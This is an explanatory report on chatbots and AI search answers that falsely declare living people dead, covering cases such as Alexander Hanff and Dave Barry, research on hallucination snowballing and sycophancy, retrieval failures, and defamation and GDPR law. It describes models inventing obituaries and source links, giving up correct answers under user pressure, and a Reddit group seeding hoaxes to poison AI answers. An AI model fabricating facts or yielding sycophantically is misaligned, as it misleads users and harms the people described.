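However, Copilot could search the web, and Windows Central does not say which pages Copilot used. A hoax or satirical article might have supplied Attenborough's name, so the explanation that the model was filling empty places is an inference. Researchers could test it by asking a model without web access for three, ten and thirty people who died in a given month. If the explanation is right, living people should start to appear at about the point where the model runs out of real deaths.

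### Alexander Hanff's conversation with ChatGPT

Alexander Hanff, a privacy specialist, avoided ChatGPT until early 2023, when a colleague posted one of its answers containing made-up information about him. Hanff then typed, "Please tell me who is Alexander Hanff." He described the result in *ChatGPT should be considered a malevolent AI and destroyed* (The Register, 2023).

The first three paragraphs of ChatGPT's answer summarised his career correctly but gave the wrong year and place of birth, London in 1971. In the fourth and last paragraph, ChatGPT wrote that he had died in 2019. Nothing in the question suggested a death, but if obituaries influenced the answer, a death would be expected at the end of a life story. His next questions, by contrast, each built on the previous answer.

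| Hanff's question | What it took for granted | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "How did he die?" | That he had died | It didn't know, because public reports gave no cause |
| "How do you know he died?" | That he had died and that there was a source | Media reports |
| "what was reported in the media" | That the media had reported it | Coverage by well-known outlets |
| "Can you provide a link to the Guardian obituary?" | That the Guardian had published an obituary | Links to articles that had never existed |

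Hanff had written for the Guardian and knew many of the journalists who covered his field, so he would probably have heard of any such obituary. He searched the web for days and found nothing to suggest that he had died. After he posted about the conversation, several other people asked ChatGPT who he was and got very similar answers, which mentioned obituaries in several outlets. They were probably all using the same model, so the similarity does not show that a false report existed. Hanff does not mention whether their answers also gave 2019, which would have helped to distinguish a remembered date from an invented one.

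By Hanff's last question, both his wording and ChatGPT's earlier replies treated the obituary as real, so a link was the natural continuation. News sites build their web addresses in regular patterns, which a model can imitate for an article that does not exist. Hanff expected the request for a link to expose the error, but it also prompted ChatGPT to produce more text of the same kind. This is a simpler explanation than Hanff's, who described ChatGPT as "doubling down on the lie" and wondered what else it might do to avoid discovery.

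Newer models show a similar pattern. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported false claims. About 12 percent contained outright invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an evidence-based article. Fan and colleagues tested models that were required to cite sources. On research questions without web search, 28.1 percent of GPT-5.2's claims and 38.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's had a faulty reference. With web search, both rates dropped to about 7 percent or less.

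### How one false statement leads to others

A model predicts each new token from all the text so far, including its own mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of this by putting 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified the answer. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9,677 is prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors, but in a separate conversation it recognised that 13 is not a factor. In separate conversations, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own false justifications, and GPT-4 identified 87 percent.

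The models therefore made many of these false statements to fit an answer they had already given, not because they lacked knowledge. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a related account, in which a false premise or a series of wrong answers strengthens the model's association with the false output. In a new conversation, ChatGPT might likewise have denied that the Guardian had published an obituary of Hanff, but he doesn't report trying this.

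*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measures the effect in longer answers. It compares claims that followed a supported claim with claims that followed an unsupported one, in Qwen3 models of different sizes. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim made the next one 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the factor was 1.71, which raised the chance from about 29 to about 50 percent. Larger models made fewer errors to begin with, but each error was more likely to lead to another.

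Difficult subjects could explain part of this correlation, since a model that knows little about a person will make several errors anyway. Chakrabarti therefore also looked at only the answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the correlation remained. Chakrabarti then adjusted the models' choice of tokens where they diverged most from a stronger model. This cut the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone.

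Zhao and colleagues found little such damage after a false first sentence in GPT-4o's biographies, but a model can get a detail such as a birthday wrong without needing further false statements to support it. If it says that a living man has died, any obituary it then writes must be false, just as any factors it gives to show that a prime number is not prime must be wrong. A false claim of death therefore probably does more harm to what follows, especially if the user asks about the death.

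Errors can also carry over from one reply to the next. Fan and colleagues found that in three-turn conversations, the share of unsupported claims rose in later turns when the task required citations, and 3 to 20 percent of the wrong references in the first answer came up again. Errors became less frequent in programming tasks, apparently because the questions became narrower. Hanff's questions also became narrower, but each one concerned something ChatGPT had invented. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) tested the effect of earlier turns more directly by degrading them. Worse earlier turns led to more false statements in the final answer.

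### When the user objects

ChatGPT apologised when Polanco and his colleague told it that he was alive. A model that tends to agree with users would have accepted the correction whether or not it already had the right information, so the apology doesn't show that ChatGPT had it.

A model's agreement with an objection is evidence for the objection only to the extent that the model would have been less likely to agree if the objection were false. If a chatbot accepts "he is alive" 95 percent of the time when this is true and 90 percent when it is false, its agreement raises the odds that he is alive by a factor of only 1.06.

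Models often give up correct answers under pressure. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Laban and colleagues found in 2024 that models reversed their answers about 46 percent of the time after a simple "are you sure?" *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much lower rates, 4 to 11 percent after the same question and 15 to 34 percent when the user insisted on something false. The studies used different models and tasks, so the lower figures do not necessarily mean models have improved.

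*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined whether models keep the answers they are most confident in. When asked "Are you sure?", chat models abandoned between 6 and 52 percent of the correct answers in which they had been most confident. Models with only pretraining mostly kept their answers, so the habit seems to come from post-training. When the user suggested a different answer, some chat models gave in about as often when they had been confident as when they had not. The paper calls this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would resist more when it had better grounds for its answer.

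Researchers disagree about whether objections ever help. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that a challenge with no new information makes models abandon correct answers but does not make them fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such a challenge can lead to real corrections if the model has room to reason before it answers. Differences in reply length may explain much of the disagreement. Neither result covers a user who says the person is alive, because that objection contains the answer.

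Agreement isn't guaranteed either. ChatGPT kept denying Cheney's death through several objections from Abernathy, who was right.

### Whether a correction reaches other users

A correction in a chat affects the later replies in that conversation, but it does not change the model's weights, which are the same for every user. Some chatbots also save notes for a user's later conversations, though these don't affect other people's answers. Vu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most models were "trained once and never updated". Developers now replace their models often, and some train on conversations, so a correction could influence a later version, but one user's remark would be a tiny part of the training text.

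Even for the person who makes it, a correction may not last, as Gerard Corbett found when ChatGPT declared him dead a second time.

Hanff reported a better outcome, writing that ChatGPT "no longer tells people I am dead" because several people had told it he was alive. The answers may well have changed, but he doesn't say how many people checked, how often, or whether they used new conversations. Anyone who corrected ChatGPT and asked again in the same chat would have got the right answer without changing what other users were told.

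The timing also counts against his explanation. Only about a week passed between his first conversation and the article, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model on a handful of chats in that time. Chance could explain the change, since ChatGPT can answer the same question by reporting a death in one conversation and not in the next. OpenAI could also have updated ChatGPT for other reasons, or intervened after Hanff complained publicly and wrote to the company. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have had to ask about Hanff in many new conversations before and after the corrections, and about other living people whom ChatGPT had declared dead without anyone correcting it.

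## Search-based answers, shared names and false sources

Retrieval makes a chatbot much better at reporting recent deaths. But a single false page, or a true page about someone else with the same name, can lead it to declare a living person dead.

### From a question to a summary

Google doesn't publish full details of how it produces AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a custom version of Google's Gemini model that works with the company's ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Most search-based systems follow roughly the same four steps.

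| Step | What the system does | How a false death can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the user's question into one or more searches | "What happened to her?" matches an obituary better than a staff page |
| Ranked pages | Picks the pages that seem to fit best | A namesake's obituary, a hoax or a joke ranks highly |
| Extracted passages | Cuts out the parts closest to the query | The passage contains the name and the death, but not the details that identify the person |
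| Written summary | Predicts a reply from the passages and the question | The model joins passages about two people, or drops the words that mark a report as false |

Xu and his co-authors collected 7,583 AI Overviews in the United States in March and April 2026, which cited a median of eight pages each. On average, 29.8 percent of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Someone who checks a reported death by reading those results may not find the page it came from.

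Many systems extract passages by splitting pages into short pieces and representing each piece as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They then take the pieces whose numbers are closest to the query's. A piece that contains a person's name and mentions a death will be close to a question about what happened to that person, even if it describes someone else.

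Google has said that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model has to work from the pages it retrieves. That may well be true of deaths invented without any source, like Tony Polanco's, but in most of the cases below, a page did report a death.

### Dave Barry and the other Dave Barry

In his July 2025 column "Death by AI", Dave Barry described searching for his own name on Google, which offered a list of related questions starting with "What happened to Dave Barry?" The answer, which included his photograph and mentioned his Pulitzer Prize, was that he had died on 20 November 2024. In a passage that Ground News (2025) reproduces, Barry wrote that two physicians had examined him in recent months and that he was fairly sure one of them would have mentioned his death.

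PPC Land reports that Barry used Google's feedback form to say that he was the humor columnist and "very much alive." The new version still included his supposed death and omitted correct information about his career. Google's system replaced that information with details about another Dave Barry, a political activist from Dorchester, a neighbourhood of Boston.

Barry tried a help chat, explaining that he was neither dead nor a political activist in Dorchester. It replied that it didn't understand and asked him to use "short phrases." He shortened the message twice and got general help options. After more feedback, the overview described him as alive but made new mistakes about his column and the dates of his recent books. He didn't contest those. Later the overview again said he had died, giving the same date. A subsequent version mentioned "some confusion" and described him as alive.

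The date almost certainly came from the activist. His friend Ed Cook wrote in a Dorchester Reporter tribute that "Dave Barry died last Nov. 20, of renal failure". Google gave the same day and month, which would happen by chance about one time in 365.

The year of the activist's death is less certain, because Cook's tribute doesn't give one. PPC Land says he died in 2016, but its dates are unreliable. Its timeline spreads the changes in Barry's status over 18 to 21 July, although the column describing all of them appeared on 18 July. The simplest reading is that the activist died in 2024 and Google attached the correct date to the wrong man. If he died earlier, Google also got the year wrong. That would be an easy mistake to make with a phrase like "last Nov. 20", which means 2024 only if the text is assumed to be new.

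Google also got the cause of death slightly wrong. Its first answer gave the cause as cancer, according to TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?* In Cook's account, the activist had cancer for a long time but died of kidney failure, and told his nephew on his deathbed that at least the cancer hadn't got him. Shortening this account too much would produce Google's version.

None of these accounts identifies the page that Google's system used, but Cook's tribute shows how a passage read on its own can leave unclear which person it is about. The first paragraph is about Cook's own youth. The second reports the death of "Dave Barry" and praises his fighting spirit, but Dorchester, politics and his work are not mentioned until the third. A system that extracted only the second paragraph would have a name, a date and a cause of death, but nothing to show that this Dave Barry was not the columnist.

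It is unclear why the answer kept changing. Barry's feedback may have removed some sources or triggered a new summary each time, and the model may also have produced different text from the same passages. The claim that he had died returned after a correction, which suggests that the feedback did not resolve the confusion between the two men.

Adam Engst, who wrote the TidBITS article, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and You.com the same question, and all five answered acceptably. When he asked about himself, Perplexity's answer also mentioned a lawyer in Seattle who shares his name. Engst suspects that Google gives up accuracy for speed, since the assistants took 3 to 15 seconds to start answering and Google's search took 0.19 seconds. His guess is reasonable, but the comparison can't confirm it, because Barry's column was on the web by then and Google's overview was also right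 when Engst tried it.

### Why shared names are hard for a retrieval system

Databases can give each person a separate identifier, but a web page usually contains only the name. The system has to work out who the page is about from how well known each candidate is and how well the details fit. In terms of odds:

odds(columnist : activist) = prior odds × P(details | columnist) / P(details | activist)

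Suppose, with invented numbers, that 19 of every 20 pages containing "Dave Barry" are about the columnist, so the prior odds that a page is about him are 19 to 1. A passage mentions a job with Boston's mayor and a local Democratic committee, and these details are 1,000 times as likely in a text about the activist. The odds fall to 19 to 1,000, and the chance that the passage is about the columnist is under 2 percent. Without such details, the odds stay at 19 to 1, and a system that relies on fame will assign the death to the columnist with 95 percent confidence.

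A column that Barry published in 2025 would show that he didn't die in 2024. But the system would have to retrieve that column, read its date and compare it with the reported date of his death. A language model can do this when given both texts, but nothing in the basic four steps ensures that it will.

But when an obscure living person shares a name with a famous dead one, most of the retrieved pages will describe the dead person, and the summary may accurately describe the wrong person. A user who knows the living person might notice that the career is wrong too. The error in Barry's first answer was harder to spot because everything else, including the photograph, seemed right.

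The same failure can also make dead people appear to be alive. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) described asking Google which American presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Google's AI answered that Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, had graduated in 2005, and that William Harrison had graduated in 1953 and again in 1974. The years came from the university's own page listing alumni who shared a president's name, but Google's system used the list without taking into account the explanation that went with it.

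The graduation years are real, and only the link to the person is wrong. Forrester reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech, so the company can be responsible for such a link even if every source is accurate.

### Jokes, fake obituaries and vandalism

Some pages are themselves false. Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in 2024, they repeated jokes from Reddit and articles from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Willison called gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs" in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*. Readers recognise satire partly by the publication's name and the absurdity of the claim, but an extracted passage may omit the name, and a satirical report of a death may not be absurd.

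Reporting on an error can also keep it going. After Google's AI recommended glue on pizza, The Verge asked it how much glue to use and got the same advice, this time citing a Business Insider article about the blunder. Fortune (2024) called this a "self-fulfilling feedback loop". A news story about a false death can cause the same problem, since it contains the person's name, the word "died" and often the false date. If a summary of the story leaves out the word "falsely", it repeats the error.

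Fake obituaries are a more direct danger because their publishers want people to find them. The Verge reported in 2024 on sites that mass-produce them. These obituaries give a full name, a date and a cause of death, so they look like good answers to a question about whether someone has died. If the operators publish the same story on several sites, a system also finds several pages that agree. Two independent reports, each ten times as likely to appear if the person has died as if they are alive, would together multiply the odds of a death by 100. If one report is a copy of the other, the two together multiply the odds only by 10. A system that counts agreeing pages without checking where they got the story will be far too confident.

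Low-quality sites can also add false details to a real death. In August 2025, an AI Overview stated that Eminem had performed at the funeral of Jackie Bezos, the mother of Amazon's founder, and that Elon Musk had attended. The funeral was a small private service. Reporters traced the false claims to several websites, including BBCmovie.cc, and to a Facebook post with AI-generated pictures, according to Particle.news' *Google Corrects AI Overview That Falsely Claimed Eminem Performed*.

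A usually reliable source can be briefly wrong. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* reconstructs the vandalism of Altman's Wikipedia page on 12 August 2026. At 09:47 UTC, an editor rewrote the opening to say that he had been assassinated in Seattle that day, and changed the page to the past tense. A volunteer reverted the edit 42 minutes later, at 10:29. Kolbe, Bri and colleagues (2026) give the same duration in *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life*, published in Wikipedia's community newspaper. Google's information box nevertheless showed a date of death, next to text that still described Altman as the current chief executive of OpenAI.

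The box took the date from the Knowledge Graph. AI Overviews also draw on the Knowledge Graph, so a false date there could plausibly appear in a written summary.

Copying a page more often makes such errors shorter but more frequent, so the average exposure does not change. Suppose a false death stays on a page for 42 minutes. A system that copies the page every 24 hours has about a 3 percent chance of copying the false version, which it would then show for 24 hours. If it copies the page every hour, the chance rises to 70 percent, but the error lasts one hour. The average exposure is 42 minutes in both cases.

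Some copies last much longer than the original. In *The correction runs on a different clock*, onyxdigital (2026) recalls a false Wikipedia biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler that stayed on two other reference sites for three weeks after Wikipedia corrected it in 2005. Wikipedia records the time of every edit, but Google doesn't publish such a record for its boxes, so outsiders can't tell how long the false date stayed there.

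The same article also examined a report that vandals had edited a second AI executive's Wikipedia page the next day to list him as dead. Six months of edits to the page contained no such change. The report apparently came from one outlet, whose headline had grouped the two executives together, so stories about false death claims evidently need checking too.

### The rabies story

In June 2026, Search Assist, the AI answer feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, displayed a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer also included a report of Vice President JD Vance's death and made-up details about Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

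Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traced the claim to a joke on r/poisonAI, a Reddit group with about 45,000 subscribers that has posted absurd falsehoods since January 2026 in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. A favourite theme was Vance's supposed death from rabies, which members mourned in dozens of posts. WKNA49, a site that looked like a local news outlet, then presented the story as news. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist cited that article together with a real ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which didn't mention Trump.

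This case involved several of the four steps. The false article had little competition in a search about Trump and a death from rabies, because hardly any accurate pages connect the two when nobody has yet had a story to deny. The ABC report matched the part of the query about rabies. The model combined the article with the report, and its answer named a well-known news organisation that had reported nothing of the kind.

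A careful person would have asked why no major newspaper had the story. A president's death would lead news sites around the world within minutes, so the lack of coverage was strong evidence that he was alive. McNeal made the same point about Altman. A retrieval system looks for passages that match the query, so it doesn't show the model that coverage is missing. The model could still infer that the person was alive if the system searched the main news sites for confirmation and reported that it had found none.

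This reasoning works much less well for people who are not famous. National newspapers would not report a retired teacher's death even if it were real, so the lack of coverage does not show that a page reporting it is false.

DuckDuckGo corrected the answer, announced updates and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. The Reddit group did intend to trick it, though the trick was simple. According to onyxdigital, the AI of Brave, another search company, also repeated part of the rabies story. A Brave spokesperson said that search engines are not oracles of truth, with or without AI.

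### What the check of 98,020 claims measured

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that about one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacks support. Over 40 days they ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the resulting overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages.

| Result | Share of claims |
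|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to the 11.0 percent of claims that were unsupported (after rounding). To check the method, two people labelled 100 of the claims and then resolved their disagreements. The model's label matched their final label in 98 cases.

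An unsupported claim can still be true. The researchers did not collect the text of pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which some overviews cite. About 60 percent of the claims that the cited pages contradicted or did not mention came from overviews with at least one such link. If those links supported all of these claims, the rate of unsupported claims would drop from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent. The true figure is probably in between, since a link to a video doesn't show that the video supports the claim.

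A claim can also appear unsupported because the source page has changed. Only 48 percent of claims on climate topics had support, mostly because people had searched for the weather. Google took temperatures from a live feed, and the weather page showed different numbers by the time the researchers collected it, hours or days later. Similarly, if an overview had repeated the false report of Altman's death, a check an hour later would have found a Wikipedia page that described him as alive.

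The opposite problem, that a supported claim can be false, matters more for false death claims. The study tested whether the overview agreed with its sources, not whether the sources were right. The WKNA49 article reported Trump's death from rabies, so an answer that repeated it would have counted as supported. Shared names raise the same problem. "Dave Barry died on 20 November" agrees almost word for word with Cook's tribute, and the check compared each claim with the text of the page without separately testing whether both referred to the same man. This kind of study is therefore most likely to miss the two errors that retrieval adds.

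The figure also depends heavily on the method. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 AI Overviews on medical questions and could check 12,175 of their statements. An automatic checker found support for 47.1 percent, and correcting for its strictness raised the estimate to 56.7 percent, with a range of 45.3 to 68.6. In the same year, Xu and his co-authors found support for almost 95 percent of health claims. They had only 74 health overviews, and they accepted support from any page the overview cited, which may be a more generous test.

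Neither figure is much help in estimating the risk to a private individual. Half of the searches in the larger study concerned sports, and all of them were popular when the researchers ran them, but few people's names ever become popular searches.

### What retrieval fixes and what it adds

Retrieval helps most when the model's training data about a person is sparse or out of date. A system that finds this morning's reports can confirm Dick Cheney's death rather than deny it. For a journalist like Polanco, a few profiles in the present tense should outweigh the model's tendency to follow the form of an obituary, as they apparently did when the Bing chatbot described him.

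The two new risks, namesakes and false pages, depend on what else the system finds. There are so many current pages about a famous person that one false report should stand out, but famous people also attract the most hoaxes. An obscure person attracts few hoaxes, but there may be so little text about them online that a namesake's obituary is the best match. Search results probably overrepresent deaths, as the training text does.

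Unlike Polanco's invented dates, a wrong date taken from a web page can stay the same over many attempts because the page stays the same, so repeating the question is a poor test. It is better to open the link that comes with the answer and check whether the page is about the right person, when it was published, and whether anyone else has independently reported the death.

Companies can correct such errors quickly once they know about them. Google removed Altman's date of death the same day, and DuckDuckGo fixed its answer without retraining a model. But Altman is one of the most searched names in technology. The false claim that Dave Barry had died reappeared after he reported it, even though he has a large readership. As onyxdigital points out, an ordinary person may learn of the mistake only when a relative calls or a bank refuses a payment, and there may be no public page with a history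 showing where it came from.

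## Complaints, lawsuits and whether a false report of death is defamatory

A living person whom a chatbot has declared dead can easily prove the statement false, but in the United States that is probably not enough to win a defamation suit. Defamation law protects reputation, and courts have mostly held that a false report of death does not harm it. The Supreme Court of New Jersey explained why in *Decker v. Princeton Packet* (1989), a case about a newspaper.

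### The false obituary of Marcy Decker

On 15 February 1985 the Princeton Packet reported that Marcy Goldberg Decker, aged 31, had "died suddenly Feb. 11." She was alive, although the obituary gave her age, home town and family correctly.

The paper's executive editor had found the notice in a lobby box for press releases. It was typed on plain white paper and had no signature or telephone number. The colleague who normally handled obituaries was on vacation, and she later testified that she would have called the family about an unsigned obituary. The executive editor treated the notice like any other press release and printed it without checking. Decker phoned the paper two days after publication, and it printed a retraction two days later.

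Decker, her son and her mother sued. She alleged that she had lost her job and given up looking for a home in Princeton partly because of the obituary, and that her husband had tried to use it against her in a custody dispute. Three courts in turn rejected the claims without a trial, the last by six votes to none. No court decided whether the obituary had caused these losses.

The New Jersey court started from the usual definition of a defamatory statement as a false one that injures a person's reputation, exposes them to hatred, contempt or ridicule, or makes them lose the good will and confidence of others. A judge first considers whether a reasonable reader could understand the words that way. If not, the case ends, even if the words are false and did damage. The court concluded that "Death is a natural state and demeans no one," and the obituary did not accuse Decker of anything.

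It also reasoned that the public has an interest in obituaries, that mistakes in them seemed rare, and that a newspaper can promptly print a correction, as the Packet did.

The opinion quotes a slightly different definition from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. It covers words that harm a person's reputation in a way that lowers them in the community's estimation "or to deter third persons from associating or dealing with him." Decker could have relied on the last part, since a report of death deters people from dealing with someone, but under this definition the lost dealings have to result from harm to the person's reputation. An editor who believes that a journalist has died stops offering her work without thinking any less of her, so proof of the lost job would probably not have saved Decker's claim.

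### The claim for emotional distress

Decker, whose lawyer had conceded that she could not show intent, also argued that the paper's carelessness had caused her emotional harm. New Jersey law required her to show that the paper could have foreseen genuine and substantial distress in an average person. The same court had held in an earlier case that aggravation, embarrassment, headaches and lost sleep were not severe enough. In Decker's case, it ruled that the likely reaction to one's own obituary was similar, "annoyance, embarrassment, and irritation", and could not justify damages.

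This is the less convincing half of the decision. Decker had attempted suicide twice before the obituary appeared, but her vulnerability didn't count because the test concerned the average person. The court reached the same conclusion about her mother and son. The lower appeals court had reasoned that any shock Decker felt must have passed quickly, because she knew she was alive. A mother who reads of her daughter's death and can't reach her would not know that. The opinion does not record whether either relative believed the report, or for how long.

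Relatives have no defamation claim of their own either. The trial court pointed out that the notice was about Decker, so it could not defame her family.

The New Jersey court had a constitutional reason for treating the two kinds of claim alike. The First Amendment limits defamation suits against the press, and a plaintiff who lost on defamation could otherwise get around those limits by recovering for distress over the same article.

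### Exceptions, other states and English law

A false obituary can still be defamatory if it adds something disgraceful. The New Jersey court's main example was *Estill v. Hearst Publishing* (1951), in which a newspaper reported that a lawyer died "a broken man" because of a curse on the associates of the outlaw John Dillinger. A federal appeals court let the lawyer sue over the supposed circumstances of his death. Someone who maliciously publishes a false notice to expose a person to ridicule can also be liable. This rule might have applied to whoever left the typed page in the Packet's lobby, but Decker could name this person only as "John Doe" in his complaint.

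The opinion cites agreeing decisions from New York in 1912, 1947 and 1985, from New Mexico in 1937, and from a federal court in Virginia in 1958. In the oldest, *Cohen v. New York Times*, the judges reasoned that death comes to everyone, so a false report of it implies no misconduct: "Prematurity is the sole peculiarity." These decisions all predate the web, and the New Jersey court described the rule as the view of most American authority, which does not mean that every state has adopted it.

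English law probably leads to the same result, though this is inferred from its general test rather than from a ruling on an obituary. To be defamatory, the words must lower the claimant in the eyes of right-thinking people. Since the Defamation Act 2013, the claimant must also show that publication caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation.

English law has a separate claim, malicious falsehood, for damaging untruths that do not affect reputation. In *Ratcliffe v Evans* (1892), a newspaper had reported that an engineering firm no longer existed, much like a false report of a person's death, and the Court of Appeal upheld damages for the firm's loss of business. American law has a similar claim, usually called injurious falsehood. Both are hard to use against a chatbot's maker because the claimant generally has to prove malice, and usually nobody at the company knows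 that the model has confabulated a date of death.

### How the rule applies to chatbots

Most false death claims by language models fit the *Decker* rule closely. ChatGPT's false obituary of Tony Polanco was full of praise, and cancer, the supposed cause of Dave Barry's death, is not disgraceful. Obituaries tend to praise people, so if obituaries in the training text caused some of these errors, they also gave the companies some legal protection.

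The rule might not apply if a chatbot invented a disgraceful cause of death, such as a suicide during a fraud trial, or confused the person with a criminal of the same name. In either case, the suit would be about the disgrace falsely attributed to the person, and the false report of death would add little to the claim.

Many of the known victims would also have trouble proving publication, which in defamation law means that someone other than the plaintiff received the statement. Gerard Corbett and Steve Dunlop asked ChatGPT about themselves, so the answers they reported went only to them. Polanco is in a better position because a colleague received the answer first, but someone who works with Polanco would hardly believe it.

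A plaintiff could argue that *Decker* should not extend to AI systems. The court worded its holding for a newspaper that mistakenly prints an obituary "and then retracts its mistake", and its practical reasons apply poorly to chatbots. A model that invents a death isn't reporting news. Nobody has measured whether such errors are rare, and a chatbot has no later edition in which the same readers can find a correction. In Barry's case, the false claim came back after Google's system had dropped it. These differences might help most with a claim for distress. A defamation claim over a death alone would most likely still fail, because the court's central point, that death demeans no one, applies to any publisher.

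None of the AI defamation suits described below is based on a false death claim alone. The *Decker* rule may partly explain this, since a lawyer who knows it would probably advise against suing.

### The European duty of accuracy

European data protection law offers a more promising route because it does not depend on reputation. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. A statement that a living man died in 2019 is inaccurate even if nobody thinks worse of him because of it.

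The GDPR covers only living people, so it applies to a false claim that someone has died but not to a false claim that a dead person is alive, such as ChatGPT's denial that Dick Cheney had died.

Two complaints test how the duty applies to chatbots. Both come from noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna that brings cases for individuals. The better known concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. According to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children, tried to murder his third son and been sentenced to 21 years. The output correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children.

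The story accused Holmen of murder, which would be defamatory almost anywhere. It also falsely said that two living children were dead. That claim would not defame the children under the *Decker* rule, but it is inaccurate personal data about each of them under the GDPR. The noyb complaint, however, names only Holmen as the complainant.

noyb's *Complaint* (2025), dated 20 March, went to Norway's data protection authority. (Norway applies the GDPR although it is not in the European Union.) It objects to the processing of personal data that leads to inaccurate outputs, and noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model. OpenAI shows users a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A noyb lawyer dismissed this in an article on the Holmen case that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* reproduces: "You can't just spread false information"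 and then add a small disclaimer. The same article puts the maximum penalty at 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The case has since moved to the Irish Data Protection Commission, OpenAI's lead authority, which sent noyb an update on 30 June 2025. The annual report still lists the complaint as pending.

The other complaint, from April 2024, is closer to an ordinary false death claim because the error was neutral. ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, who asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data and could only block it for certain prompts, which leaves the false information in the system. If regulators decide that the accuracy duty covers a wrong date of birth, it should cover a wrong date of death too.

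After 19 months, noyb's timeline of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending. The Austrian authority first tried to arrange a settlement. OpenAI then answered the public figure's request for access to their data, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September 2024 the Austrian authority concluded that it could not decide the case alone, and in January 2025 the Irish commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit. An Austrian authority normally has six months to decide a complaint, but cross-border cases require authorities in different countries to cooperate.

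The result may depend on how regulators interpret "every reasonable step". OpenAI can argue that no reasonable step would correct a single fact in a model's weights. noyb's position is roughly that a company that cannot correct personal data should not be producing it. Regulators will also have to decide what counts as inaccurate in a system that gives different answers to the same question. If ChatGPT wrongly described a living man as dead in one conversation out of 20 and as alive in the rest, about 100 of every 2,000 people who asked about him would read that he had died.

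People can also approach the company themselves. Alexander Hanff, the privacy specialist whom ChatGPT declared dead, wrote to OpenAI in 2023. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond to a request to correct personal data. If it refuses, the person can complain to a regulator or go to court. A letter alone produces no ruling that others could rely on, and noyb's experience suggests that the later steps are slow. The organisation has 460 pending cases, and its own analysis found that only 1.3 percent of cases before European authorities end in a fine. noyb campaigns for stricter enforcement, so it has an interest in that figure, but the dates of its two OpenAI complaints also suggest that the process is slow.

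### What the AI defamation cases have decided

Courts have reached few final decisions about defamation by AI systems. The main cases all concern accusations of crime or dishonesty, but several of the same questions would arise if a false report of death also included a defamatory claim.

| Case | False statement | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host stood accused of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
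| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state had sued a solar company | Back in state court since January 2026, with no decision yet on defamation |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | A judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | A former FBI operative was serving a life sentence for murder | A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 |
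| MacIsaac v. Google, Ontario | A fiddler had convictions for sexual offences | MacIsaac ended the suit in 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers had dubious business practices | Google lost in May 2026 and announced an appeal |

#### Whether readers believe a chatbot

Mark Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI largely because of the circumstances in which one journalist, Fred Riehl, read a ChatGPT answer about him. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that Riehl had asked about a lawsuit, and the answer included a claim that Walters was accused of defrauding the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Walters had no part in that lawsuit. The Georgia court refused to dismiss his case at the start, but ruled for OpenAI after the two sides exchanged evidence.

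In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court summarised the Georgia test as Google presented it. The Georgia judge considered whether the context would mislead a reasonable reader, and then whether Riehl had believed the answer. Unrebutted expert testimony about OpenAI's warnings supported the company. A false death claim would often fail such a test because the people most likely to look someone up may know the person is alive, though a stranger would have less reason to doubt the claim.

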